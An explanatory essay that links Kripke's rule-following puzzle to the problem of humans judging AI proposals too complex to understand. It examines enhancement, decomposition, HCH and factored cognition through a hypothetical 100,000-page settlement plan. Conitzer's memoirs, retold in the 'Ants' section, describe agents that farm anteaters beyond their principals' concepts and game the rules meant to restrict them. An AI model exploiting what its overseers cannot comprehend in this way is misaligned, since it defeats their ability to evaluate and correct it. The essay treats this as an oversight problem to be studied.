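# Judging options too complex to understand by breaking them into parts

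## The problem of options too complex to judge

Decomposition is a proposed way for a person to evaluate a plan, action or outcome too large or complicated for them to understand. Someone divides the option, or the question of whether it is good, into pieces the person can judge. A rule or a further judgment then combines the answers about the pieces into an answer about the whole. Much of the interest in the idea comes from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, because a system far more capable than any human may propose things that no human can assess. The idea also has a precedent in the philosophy of language, in the debate about how a finite person can mean something by a word that applies to infinitely many cases.

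The judge is the person whose values are to settle the matter, an option is a thing to be judged, and a verdict is the judge's overall evaluation of an option. The judge has an ordinary human memory and lifespan, which are enough to judge most options. The rest are too complex, and it is hard to say how to treat them or whether the judge has a verdict on them at all.

### Plus and quus

The philosophical debate goes back to Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on what it is to follow a rule. Its central example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents it, concerns a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic now suggests that in the past she used "+" for a different function, called quus:

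- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57;
- x quus y = 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. If she meant quus, she ought to answer 5 to stay faithful to her past usage.

The number 57 is only an example, since for anyone there is some number larger than all those they have dealt with. The sceptic's challenge applies even if she has perfect recall and complete access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour. Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild, but it is logically possible, so some fact about her ought to rule it out, and the puzzle is to say which. She cannot answer by pointing to a general rule she learned as a child, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule in the same way as the plus sign.

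A natural candidate is a disposition, which is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile. Likewise, she was already disposed to say 125 before anyone asked her what 68 + 57 is. On the simplest dispositional theory, for her to mean addition by "+" is for her to be disposed to answer every question of the form "x + y = ?" with the sum. This rules out quus as first defined, because she was never disposed to say 5.

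Kripke replies that dispositions are finite too. In a passage quoted in *A Critique of Kripke’s Finitude Argument*, he says that some numbers are too large for his mind to grasp. Asked to add two of them, he might shrug, or die of old age before the questioner finished the question. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus to agree with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for a person to have any disposition about, and to give 5 for every other pair. The finitude problem is that nothing the person has done or would do then distinguishes the two functions.

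Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, observed that the same holds for any concept, not only those of arithmetic. If someone means horse by "horse", the word applies correctly to horses on Alpha Centauri and in Imperial Armenia, though she will never have the chance to respond to any of them. "Good" likewise applies correctly to things she will never have the chance to respond to.

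Two of Kripke's other objections to the dispositional theory also apply to value. The first is that people make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19, and a theory that defines meaning by dispositions has to count 28 as correct for that person. The second is that a disposition is a fact about what someone would say, while what they mean by a word bears on what they should say. A judge can likewise be reliably wrong by their own standards, even about options they fully understand.

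### Why enhancing the person does not help

The obvious solution is to imagine the person without her limits. With more memory, a longer life or a larger brain, she would presumably give the sum of two enormous numbers. Philosophers usually call this idealisation. We can call it enhancement when the purpose is to let someone understand an option that is otherwise too complex for them, whether the change is imagined or real.

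Kripke asked how anybody could tell what he would say if his brain were full of extra brain matter, or if a magic elixir prolonged his life. He might go mad, or he might stay sane and give answers that match addition up to some very large number and then differ from it. Podlaskowski (2012), in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, calls this the ignorance problem.

Neuroscience might eventually advance enough to predict what a given enlarged brain would do, but we would still have to choose among many possible enlarged brains. Podlaskowski calls this separate difficulty the multiplicity problem. To idealise something is to replace one of its quantities with a value it does not have, as physicists do when they treat the bob of a pendulum as having no size. A person has a great many quantities, and each could be given many different values. Some of the resulting beings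 will add, while others will do something that looks like addition in every case anyone checks. We would need a way to tell which of them shows what the original person meant.

Kripke anticipated and rejected the answer that the right one is the being who carries on as she intended. Describing the ideal conditions as those in which she has the means to carry out her intentions presupposes that she already intended addition and not quus, which is what the theory was meant to explain. Podlaskowski agrees that the appeal to idealised agents is viciously circular, but he defends a different kind of dispositional theory, one that starts from the small steps an actual person can take.

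Boghossian doubts that it would help even to overcome both difficulties and identify a single enhanced adder whose answers we could predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets this later argument of his beside a comparison with glass. A glass on Earth has a disposition to break on Alpha Centauri, even though no glass would survive the trip, because we can imagine it there with all its physical characteristics intact. The adder, however, might need a brain the size of the universe to respond to numbers that are out of her reach. With a brain that size she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude that she has the potential to become world champion. Her answers to those numbers would likewise be facts about the enhanced being, not about the adder as she is.

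### From sums to values

The dispositional theory of value runs into the same problem as the one for arithmetic. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposed that our values are exactly the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Among the questions he left open were which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. If the judge can understand an option, we can apply the proposal by telling them the facts, giving them time, keeping them sober, and seeing what they say. But for an option too complex for them, the ideal conditions would have to include a mind capable of understanding it, which again means enhancing the judge.

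The finitude problem for values has the same form as before. More than one standard fits all the verdicts a judge has ever given and all those they would give on any option they could understand. On one standard, the judge's familiar concerns apply to larger options much as they do to small ones. On another, those concerns apply only up to the limit of what the judge can follow, and beyond it every option is acceptable. The second standard is as silly as quus, but rival standards for values need not be silly. A judge who cares about both privacy and safety has some rough sense of how to trade them off in a village or an office. That sense does not obviously settle the trade-off in a society whose institutions they could not follow, and two sensible people might extend it in different directions without either making a mistake.

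The multiplicity problem is also worse for the judge's values than for arithmetic. Everyone who is not a sceptic knows how to tell whether a sum is right, so in practice one could discard the enhanced adders that get sums wrong. This would be circular as a theory of meaning, but harmless if the aim is only to get sums done. The judge's values have no such independent check. If one enhanced version of the judge approves of an option and another rejects it, there is no separate way to tell which is right, because the enhanced judge was supposed to supply the answer.

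The choice between ways of enhancing the judge may rarely matter if every plausible way leads to the same verdict. Agreement does seem likely on some easy questions, such as whether to torture a million people for no reason, but an unenhanced judge can already answer those. On hard questions, we can only hope for agreement.

The gap between a finite record and an open-ended rule is also a practical problem. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the quus challenge to language models. It reports that the models added almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but that their performance collapsed at greater lengths. A system that learned from small options to predict a judge's verdicts might fail in a similar way on large ones, where nobody could check its answers.

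### Ants, and concepts nobody has

Size can make options hard to judge, but the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a worse problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 volume on the ethics of AI. He argues that if AI comes to exceed human intelligence across the board, it will probably have options that humans "could not have dreamed of" and that our concepts fit awkwardly at best. Because no human can give an example of such an option, Conitzer imagines humans serving ants, with humans in the AI's place and ants in ours.

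He assumes that these humans do what the ants want, by the ants' own concepts, and asks what success would look like. He also assumes that the ants stay as they are. He calls the human version of this the "no cyborgs and no biohacking" assumption, which rules out actual enhancement.

The chapter presents seven short memoirs by ant-aligned humans. In the first, the humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters. They never study anything, and when a disease arrives they don't know what to do. In the next, the humans have more freedom and feel satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. They farm anteaters over much of the land and release them next to the colonies for the satisfaction of killing them. The ants have no concept of a farm, so they could not have ruled this out in advance, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

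A cautious designer might therefore restrict the humans to actions that ants can recognise. In Conitzer's fifth memoir, humans under this restriction understand a fungus that is spreading among the ants. They may steer infected ants away from the colony, because ants understand being redirected, but they may not use an antifungal, because ants don't understand it. Many colonies collapse. The equivalent policy for a human judge is to reject every option the judge cannot understand. This looks safer than the farms, though Conitzer suspects that humans determined to game the rules could still steer ants towards anteaters. But the judge may also lose options as useful as the antifungal. Explanation does no better in his fourth memoir, where the humans may only inform the ants. They learn to communicate where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease at all.

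In the seventh memoir, by contrast, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they could comprehend what humans comprehend. The Council has given up on asking the ants and instead interprets their behaviour, which there are many rival theories of how to do. After some controversy, it has decided that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop at an accelerated pace. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has a meaning, because the ants would have to be different from what they are to comprehend these possibilities.

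The Council's task looks much like the multiplicity problem. An ant that understands relativity could be any of a huge number of creatures, and the Council has to settle on one before it can ask what that creature would like. It might give up and just maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but Conitzer remarks that this would depend more on the Council's own conclusions about what is good for ants than on what the ants want.

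Conitzer mentions that the judge's limits might matter less if moral realism is true, meaning that there are facts about what is right and wrong. A superintelligent AI might then discover those facts without relying on human concepts. But the right thing might turn out to be to let humanity die out slowly and fill the universe with a society of lizards, and Conitzer asks whether we would be willing to accept that. Someone who would refuse wants the judge's own values to settle the question, so they still face the problem of options too complex for the judge to evaluate.

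An option can be incomprehensible because it is too large or because it depends on concepts the judge cannot acquire. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, or as a few generations of people could by working together. People could then still weigh in on its decisions, with a lot of effort and help. The options would be too large for the judge, who would lack the time, memory and attention to understand the whole, but someone could understand each part. The ants, however, could not understand the antifungal even with unlimited time, because it depends on concepts that no ant has or can acquire.

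Conitzer thinks nobody can be confident that humans don't face options of this conceptual kind, and offers quantum physics as some evidence that we might, since people have made little progress in a century towards a good intuitive understanding of it. This evidence seems fairly weak, because physicists reason with quantum theory very successfully, so they evidently have concepts that work, even if they lack intuition. The concepts people have also change over time. Nobody in the ancient world had the concept of a bacterium, yet today a child can learn it. If people can learn the missing concept, the option is only large, and the teaching counts as part of its size. The hard cases are those where no amount of teaching would be enough, and nobody can tell in advance how common they are.

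### A plan for a million people

In a hypothetical example, an AI proposes a 100,000-page plan for a new settlement of a million people. Most of the pages make sense one at a time. They cover the route of a water main, the hours of a clinic, the rules for electing a mayor, and what happens to a house when its owner dies. But some pages rest on concepts that no person has. The AI can offer a short explanation of these, perhaps that they concern how neighbours settle quarrels, but it warns that the explanation is wrong in ways it cannot express in any human language.

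At five minutes a page and eight hours a day, a judge could read the whole plan in about 1,040 days, or four years of ordinary working weeks. By page 71,000, though, they would not remember the clinic on page 300 well enough to notice that the bus timetable there makes it useless. The plan contains roughly five billion pairs of pages, and checking each pair for such conflicts for one minute, at eight hours a day with no days off, would take more than 28,000 years. Some of the problems in a settlement will also involve more than two pages.

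We could enhance the judge, but different enhancements might lead to different verdicts. Suppose one version of the judge has a memory that holds every page at once, with the rest of their psychology unchanged, and another lives for 28,000 years and works through the pairs. The first might approve the plan while the second rejects it, having long since lost interest in clinics and mayors. The long-lived judge may have drifted from the original judge's values, but to establish that, we would need a way to tell drift from insight, and nobody knows what the original judge's values require for this plan.

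### What decomposition has to show

The decomposition reply breaks the plan into parts that the judge can understand, without changing the judge. Its precedent is a reply to Kripke, which holds that a person's dispositions to take single steps, linked together, determine the answer to a sum she could never finish. Its best-known form in AI alignment is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imagined tree in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can each consult further copies. If this works, we don't need to guess what a being with a galaxy of extra memory would think, because each question goes to an ordinary person who understands it. For it to work, three things have to be true.

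**The judge must be able to judge every piece.** The judge can easily assess the page about the water main, but may not be able to assess the pages that rely on concepts the judge lacks. Cutting those pages into smaller pieces doesn't help if each sentence, or each word, needs the same concept. Conitzer does not discuss decomposition, but his farms suggest a further danger. An ant might accept every movement involved in building an anteater farm, as long as each one looked like something ants recognise, without ever judging the farm itself. The judge's answers about the pieces must therefore also bear on what matters about the whole option.

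**The answers can be combined.** The method needs a way to turn answers about the pages, and about how the pages affect one another, into a verdict on the whole plan. Approving each of the 100,000 pages separately is not enough, because the tannery on one page may drain into the reservoir on another. The method must also reach its verdict without requiring anyone to survey all the pages at the end, since that would bring back the original problem. Holists, who think that value belongs to a whole because of how its parts occur together, doubt that any general rule for combining the answers exists.

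**The result counts as the judge's own verdict.** A procedure can give a definite answer that is nobody's own verdict, or that mostly reflects the views of whoever designed it, as the Council's formula for pleasure and pain would have done. The multiplicity problem may also return here, because there are many ways to divide 100,000 pages and many rules for combining the answers, and two of them may well give different verdicts on the settlement. If the only reason to prefer one is that it gives the verdict the judge would really hold, the defense of decomposition is circular in the same way as the defense of enhancement.

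## How small steps extend a finite ability: the case of addition

Addition is a good test case for decomposition because everybody agrees on the method and the right answers. Anybody who learned column addition at school can do each step of adding two numbers with a trillion digits each, though nobody could do the whole sum by hand. Several philosophers have replied to Kripke that being able to do each step is enough to settle the answer, so there is no need to imagine a person with a bigger brain.

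### Two hundred small sums

To add 478 and 256, a person starts with the right-hand column and works left.

| Column | Digits | Carried in | Total | Digit written | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 and 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 and 5 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 and 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The answer is 734. In each column she adds two digits, *a* and *b*, to whatever came in from the right, *c*. She writes down the last digit of the total, *d*, and passes any ten to the left as a new carry, *c′*. Every correct column therefore satisfies

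a + b + c = d + 10c′.

The largest possible total in a column is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1. Each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two, which makes 200 cases. Someone who can handle those cases can handle any column of any sum.

We can also easily prove that if every column is correct, the whole sum is correct. Carrying takes ten from one column and adds one to the next, where a one is worth ten times as much. So when we add up all the columns at their proper place values, the carries cancel, and the two original numbers add up to the number written at the bottom. We therefore know, without surveying the whole sum, that a wrong answer must have at least one wrong column.

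At one column a second, without breaks, the trillion-digit sum would take one person about 31,700 years. Suppose instead that 10,000 people each take a stretch of 100 million columns and work through it twice, once assuming a carry of 0 from the right and once assuming a carry of 1. At eight hours a day, they would finish in about 19 years. One more person could then go along the stretches from right to left and pick the correct version of each, which would take under three hours.

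A team only raises the limit, though. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, points out that a community's dispositions are finite too, and that some sums are too long for all of humanity. The reply to Kripke therefore has to be about which answer the steps determine, whether or not anyone completes them.

### From repeated procedures to composite dispositions

Blackburn proposed that what a person means by "+" is the function that fits her "extended dispositions". An answer fits them if she is disposed to give it and to stick to it after investigation, or if she would accept it if she repeated, some number of times, procedures she is disposed to use. She need not be disposed to repeat them that many times. On this view, her death in the two-billionth column, like the glass's failure to survive the trip to Alpha Centauri, only prevents a disposition she had from showing itself.

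A sceptic might suggest that a person is disposed to say 3 + 5 = 8 only when the calculation is not part of a really huge one. Blackburn replies that a glass might equally be "shmittle" instead of brittle, where shmittle things break when struck except on certain occasions nobody has observed. Someone who takes this seriously has a problem with all dispositions, not just those involved in arithmetic. Blackburn also thinks that a person following a strange rule would usually behave differently from other people early on. A bricklayer told to add bricks to a stack two at a time might take this to mean two at a time up to a thousand and four at a time after that. If he can't carry four bricks, he may well react to the order differently from his workmates long before he reaches the thousandth brick.

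Blackburn agrees with Kripke that dispositions can't explain what it is to be faithful to a rule. He argues only that they can select which function a person means.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Blackburn cannot appeal to the procedures a person adding uses, because to use a procedure is already to follow a rule, and the sceptic is asking about her rule. Its *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* adds that Blackburn's charge of general scepticism is misplaced. He answers as if the worry were that nobody can know what her extended dispositions are, but the complaint is that she has none for numbers out of her reach. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, bases his complaint about the enlarged adder on the same point, that only the dispositions she has with her present powers count.

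Neil Tennant's version, in *The Taming of the True* (1997), seems to avoid most of these problems. Tennant, who credits the idea to Jon Cogburn, thinks it extravagant to demand that a person be able to carry out every addition. In a passage that Podlaskowski quotes, Tennant suggests showing her any stretch of a computation and asking, about any part she can take in, whether it is in order. Her dispositions to deal with such parts are "factorizable", meaning they are the building blocks of every use of "+". If the stretch has 67 above 15, with 82 underneath and nothing carried in, she can confirm that it is right without knowing whether it came from the tenth column or the trillionth.

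This makes a difference to Boghossian's complaint. Only a very different creature could repeat a procedure a trillion times, but a person given the trillionth column and its carry would add it with the brain she has. The same is true of every other column, even in numbers too long for her to add. A defender can also describe the steps without mentioning rules, as tendencies to write certain marks on seeing others. The sceptic can still say that she would treat some columns oddly, and nobody can test her on all of them, but anyone can test her on whichever column the sceptic names.

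Jared Warren gave the most developed version in 2020, building on Blackburn and on work by Shogenji from 1993. As Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster*, explains it, Warren distinguishes three kinds of disposition:

- With a simple disposition, a person gives the answer directly, as most adults do for 2 + 3.
- With a complex disposition, she gets there through intermediate steps, as when she works out that 1,091 + 2,906 is 3,997.
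- With a composite disposition, she may never get through the steps, but she is disposed to take each one, and the answer is what these linked dispositions would produce.

Guardo imagines a person who adds so slowly that he would die before reaching the fourteenth column of 714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825. But that column requires only 1 + 3, which he can do today. Together, his dispositions for the fifteen columns determine the answer, 945,366,953,405,264, even though he would not live to reach it. Guardo finds this promising as a reply to the finitude problem, but he also asks why these dispositions, rather than others the person has, should settle what the person means.

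### Mistakes, and whether checking removes them

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren accepts that his solution to the finitude problem depends on solving the problem of mistakes. A careful adder who slips once in a million columns would make about a million slips in a trillion-digit sum, so even with unlimited time she would almost certainly get it wrong. A composite disposition therefore can't be a prediction of what she would write if she worked through the whole sum once.

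Warren therefore counts only some of her dispositions. She must give the answer in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, where nothing interferes with her thinking, and the answer must be stable, meaning that the share of other answers shrinks toward zero as she keeps trying. For most people, these conditions pick out the right digit in a single column. Blackburn also relies on checking, since he counts the answers a person would keep after investigating.

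Martin Kusch doubts that repeated checking has this effect. In *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006), which Podlaskowski quotes, he says that repeating a calculation does not inevitably push someone towards the right result, and that she might become less reliable the more she checks. Whether checking helps depends on the kind of mistake. If she is right nine times out of ten and her mistakes are independent, the majority of three attempts is right about 97 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 99 percent. But if she gets tired and her accuracy on later attempts falls below half, further checks are likely to do harm. Someone who never carries will say that 19 + 19 is 28 every time, so repeating the calculation will not reveal the mistake.

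Even reliable convergence may not single out a rule. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, imagines a rule that requires quus on every attempt whose number is prime (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and addition on the rest. Primes make up about 17 percent of the first thousand numbers and 8 percent of the first million, and the share keeps falling towards zero. So if a person gives the true sum every time, the share of her answers that break Berg's rule also falls towards zero. Warren's stability test therefore can't distinguish an adder from an unreliable follower of that rule. Like quus, the rule is silly, but the test was supposed to exclude such rules without relying on that judgment.

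### Keeping the columns in order

Podlaskowski accepts that competence rests on small, feasible steps, but raises two objections to Blackburn's and Tennant's versions of this idea. Both objections also bear on Warren's later version.

He calls the first the combination problem. Besides handling each column, someone who adds must start at the right, move one column to the left each time, take the carry with her, and stop when the digits run out. This requires further dispositions, which are also limited. Podlaskowski imagines a person with a wandering attention and almost no working memory adding numbers ten columns long. She may be able to add the digits in any column, but she is "arithmetically adrift", since nothing ensures that she will coordinate the columns as addition requires. With enough columns, everybody is in her position. He therefore thinks we should resist saying that a person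 has the same disposition to move on from the trillionth column as from the tenth.

For addition, this seems less serious than Podlaskowski suggests. To keep her place, she needs a mark on the paper and a carry that is either 0 or 1, and neither becomes harder to keep as the sum gets longer. In Tennant's version she is checking a finished computation, not doing the sum, and if the computation shows the carries, people can check the columns in any order and still catch every error. But no one person's steps produce the answer to the trillion-digit sum. The proof about cancelling carries takes us from the columns to the total, and the sceptic can still ask what commits her to combining the columns that way.

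### Steps that do not shrink

The second objection, which Podlaskowski calls the input problem, concerns words whose use doesn't break down into small pieces. His example is "and", as logicians use it in formal proofs. One rule allows a person to infer "*p* and *q*" from the sentences *p* and *q*, and another allows her to infer either part from "*p* and *q*". The sentences can be any length, and if *p* is too long to read in a lifetime, she can't take even one step. This problem doesn't arise in addition, because each column stays small however many there are.

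This problem may be avoidable for "and". A clerk could join two enormous sentences by copying the first letter by letter, writing "and", and copying the second. If he died halfway, another clerk could continue from the next letter, and others could check the copy in the same way. This works because the rule depends only on the form of the sentences, so the clerks don't need to understand them. The method would fail for any step that requires understanding the material.

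### Leaving memory out of the description

Podlaskowski proposes to solve both problems by leaving the person's limits out of the description of her. This proposal develops an argument in Podlaskowski and Jones's *Idealizing, Abstracting, And Semantic Dispositionalism* (2012). They argue that we could not say how to idealise a person's features without arguing in a circle, even if we could say which features to idealise without appealing to what she means.

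They recommend abstraction instead of idealisation. Idealising gives a quantity a false value, while abstracting leaves it out. A physicist who doesn't mention the temperature of a pendulum's bob abstracts from it without claiming that the bob has no temperature. We could give an adder many different larger memories, but Podlaskowski argues that there is only one way to ignore her memory, so the multiplicity problem does not arise.

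The description keeps the traits that make her competent with "+" and leaves out those that only affect her performance, such as memory capacity and attention span. Podlaskowski expects science to tell the two kinds apart, as linguists already try to do for grammar. The abstracted adder still has her dispositions to handle a column and move to the next, but she can exercise them any number of times. Leaving out performance limits is also meant to deal with sentences too long to read, and with Kusch's checker, who becomes less reliable because her attention fades.

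There is still more than one way to abstract, because we have to choose what to ignore. If the person who never carries has a failure of memory, we leave it out and she means addition. If never carrying is part of how she handles columns, we keep it in and she means a function on which 19 + 19 is 28. Neither description gives any of her traits a false value, yet they disagree about what she means. Podlaskowski cites Kowalenko's survey of research on mental arithmetic, in *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws*, which suggests that the brain systems for arithmetic can be isolated from those responsible for memory capacity. We might learn from this where her failure to carry comes from, but it would not establish that only the arithmetic system bears on what she means.

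Boghossian considers a similar separation, modelled on a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer with a tape for its data and a table of instructions. The table alone determines which function the machine computes, however short the tape. Perhaps part of the brain likewise acts as the table for addition, and our limits come from the rest. But that part is also a physical thing with a limited life, and after a while it too is disposed to "sputter rather than give an answer", so the finitude problem applies to it as well.

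It is also unclear what the abstracted adder would do. A pendulum's temperature makes little difference to its swing, so we can leave it out of a description and still predict the motion. But an adder has to remember the carry until she uses it. If we leave her memory out of the description, we can't predict whether she will. If we stipulate that she always does, we are assuming that her memory is sufficient, so we haven't left it out. Podlaskowski allows that we could describe his move as abstracting from the limits of these traits, which sounds rather close to supposing that they have no limits.

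Others have tried to treat a person's limits as interference, like a loud noise that causes her to make a mistake. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reply that a limit can't be interference if it is a lasting part of the person. Joon, in their example, is lactose intolerant but drinks milk without discomfort by adding the enzyme lactase. He is still intolerant, because the remedy comes from outside his body. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and nobody would say that he has a hidden intolerance. By the same reasoning, a person whose memory always fails on huge sums has no hidden disposition to finish them.

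This is a problem for Blackburn, and probably for the abstracted adder. It is less of a problem for Warren's version, at least for sums, because that version relies only on dispositions that an ordinary person can exercise in a few seconds. Warren's version needs Podlaskowski's abstraction only where the steps themselves are too large.

### From columns to values

Boghossian grants that separating a rule from the limits on its inputs is appealing in mathematics, but asks what the two factors would be for a concept such as *ought*. Podlaskowski sees no obvious obstacle to extending Blackburn's approach beyond mathematics, though he notes that nobody has shown it extends to every term.

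Addition has a known procedure whose steps provably determine the result, but nobody has shown that evaluation has such a procedure. A judge who considers a clinic's opening hours has no list of 200 cases to draw on, and there is no theorem that good pages make a good plan. We would have something close to a theorem if the plan's value were the sum of its pages' values. But that requires separability, which means that how we rank the options for one part does not depend on what the other parts are. This condition fails here because the best opening hours for a clinic depend on the bus timetable.

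A defender can point out that children add correctly long before they can state the method, let alone prove that it works. The judge might likewise have evaluative dispositions that fix a verdict on the settlement, even though nobody has described them. But we know that a child's steps lead to a definite answer because we can prove that the method works, and because an abacus gives the same result. Suppose the judge evaluates the settlement district by district, and then again service by service, first water, then clinics, then schools. If the first evaluation leads to approval and the second to rejection, both follow the judge's own steps, and there is no equivalent of the correct sum to show which contains the mistake. Checking may not help either, because a judge who reconsiders how much privacy to give up for safety could reach a new answer, and it is hard to tell a correction from a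 change of mind.

Abstraction is also harder to defend for values. A person's lifespan is plausibly irrelevant to what she means by "+", but it may well be relevant to what she values. A sixty-year-old judge might object to waiting fifteen years for a hospital. If we leave lifespan out of the description, it is unclear whether the judge would still object, and we may no longer be describing the same judge's values. Memory raises a similar problem, because some things people want, such as a fresh start after a quarrel, may depend on forgetting.

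For the settlement plan, the combination problem is deciding what to carry from one page to the next. A column in addition passes on only a 0 or a 1, so the team of adders could prepare for both. Page 300 of the plan may give the clinic's hours, its location and whom it treats, and nobody knows in advance which of these will matter on page 71,000. If a stretch of the plan depended on only twenty yes-or-no facts from earlier pages, preparing for every possibility would mean judging it more than a million times. Short notes will leave out some of the facts that matter, and keeping everything would mean reading the whole plan again. Somebody also has to decide which of the five billion pairs of pages to consider together, which may take better judgment than assessing any single page.

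The input problem becomes that some pages, or groups of pages, cannot be divided into parts the judge understands. The pages on how neighbours settle quarrels are one example, because they rely on concepts that no person has. A 3,000-page legal code might be another, if its fairness depends on how all its rules work together. A clerk could copy these pages perfectly and check that later pages quote them accurately, because both tasks only require matching the text. But the judge has to understand what the rules do to say whether they are good.

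## Splitting a question among many limited judges

Most questions, unlike column addition, have no set procedure for dividing up the work. Factored cognition is the attempt to solve hard problems anyway, through many small, mostly independent pieces of thinking, none of which requires seeing the whole problem.

### A hundred assistants with fifteen minutes each

*Factored Cognition*, which describes the research organisation Ought's project of the same name, starts with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. In that time, the person can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations. But someone who has never heard of the relevant part of physics can't say what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Suppose the person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, each of which also has 15 minutes but runs so fast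 that its answer comes back at once. Then suppose each copy has 100 assistants of its own, and so on.

The unlimited version of this is HCH, a name that comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. We can define it one level at a time. Let H₀(Q) be the answer the judge gives to a question Q when working alone. Then

Hₙ₊₁(Q) = the judge's answer to Q when they can put questions to Hₙ.

At level 1 the judge consults copies who work alone, and at level 2 they consult copies who can each consult copies who work alone. HCH has infinitely many levels. It may not always give an answer, since a judge might pass every question on unchanged, or their answers might keep changing as we add levels. Any real attempt has to stop at some level, so it forms a tree of finite depth. The original question is the root, and the questions that copies answer without asking anyone else are the leaves.

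In HCH, each copy of the judge that receives a question chooses the subquestions, can use earlier replies to decide what to ask next, and then combines the answers. The assembly rule, which turns answers about parts into an answer about the whole, is just the judge's own judgment, applied repeatedly to small amounts of material. No copy does more than the judge could do today, like the adder in Warren's account who handles one column. Whether the tree as a whole amounts to an enhanced judge is a separate question.

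If each person has 100 assistants, a tree with two levels below the root contains 10,101 people and provides about 2,500 hours of thought. With five levels, it contains about ten billion people and provides about 290,000 years of thought. But the person at the root still has only 15 minutes. An assistant who somehow comes to understand supersymmetry can pass on only text, and more assistants won't help if the person at the root would need months of study to follow it.

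Choosing the questions has a similar limit. People who work on a hard problem for years often learn what they should have asked by answering something else first, and they may repeat this thousands of times. A copy with 15 minutes can do it only a few times. It can't simply delegate the choice either, because choosing a good question may require most of the understanding the answer was supposed to provide. The combination and input problems recur here, with understanding as the difficulty instead of carries and long sentences.

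### The settlement plan in 11,111 readings

In the simplest tree for the settlement plan, nobody has to choose any questions. Each reader takes ten pages and condenses them into one. This turns 100,000 pages into 10,000, then 1,000, then 100, then ten. The reader at the root reads those ten pages and gives a verdict. In total the tree needs

10,000 + 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 = 11,111 readings,

over five levels. At five minutes a page, each reading takes 50 minutes, and all of them together involve only 11 percent more reading than going through the plan once. With 10,000 readers working side by side, the reading would take a little over four hours, plus the time to write the summaries. One judge would have needed four years.

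The trouble is that no reader below the root sees anything from both the clinic on page 300 and the bus timetable on page 71,000. The root sees one page that summarizes the first 10,000 pages of the plan and another that summarizes pages 70,001 to 80,000. Neither is likely to mention when one clinic closes or when one bus leaves. Only about one pair of pages in 11,000 reaches the same reader in full. For nine pairs in ten, the root is the first reader to see anything from both pages.

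A tree that starts from questions makes the conflict easier to find, as long as a judge thinks to ask the relevant question. The judge at the root might ask whether people can get to the clinics while they are open. One copy would then ask for each clinic's hours and another for the buses that stop nearby. The readers at the leaves would look for those facts and report them back up the tree.

A judge who has lived in a town will think of clinics and buses, and probably of tanneries and reservoirs. They are less likely to think of a conflict that no town has ever had, and a plan from a far more capable AI may well contain such conflicts. Judges can combine the two kinds of tree by using the summaries to find questions to ask. But this only works if the writer of a summary kept the detail that would prompt the question.

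### Independent mistakes and shared ones

Suppose each reader has a 0.1 percent chance of making a serious mistake, and that mistakes are independent. The chance that all 11,111 readings are correct is

0.999¹¹'¹¹¹ ≈ 0.0015 percent.

We should expect about eleven mistakes. Counting every mistake is a stricter test than the judge needs, because ten will probably be at the lowest level, and many will concern things like park benches. But one could concern the reservoir, and the root judge can't tell whether it does.

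The obvious remedy is to have three people do each reading and take the majority answer. A step then fails only if at least two of them make a mistake, which happens about three times in a million. This triples the work and raises the chance that every step succeeds to about 97 percent.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, made a similar method work with language models on a much longer task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, single models had gone wrong within a few hundred steps at most. Meyerson and colleagues instead used a separate model call for each move, and gave it only the strategy, the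 position of the disks and the previous move. They repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability *p*, and we assume the worst case in which all wrong calls agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With *k* = 3 and a small, cheap model, the system made every move correctly. If the readers of the settlement plan could vote the same way, with the same 0.1 percent error rate, the chance of any failure in the whole tree would be about 0.001 percent.

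But the puzzle is easier than the plan in two important ways. Every prompt included the overall strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues call this execution, as opposed to insight, and say that insight may involve uncertainty at each step that voting can't remove. Each move also had one right answer, so the program could count votes by exact match. Two good summaries of the same ten pages will rarely match exactly, so somebody has to judge whether they agree on what matters.

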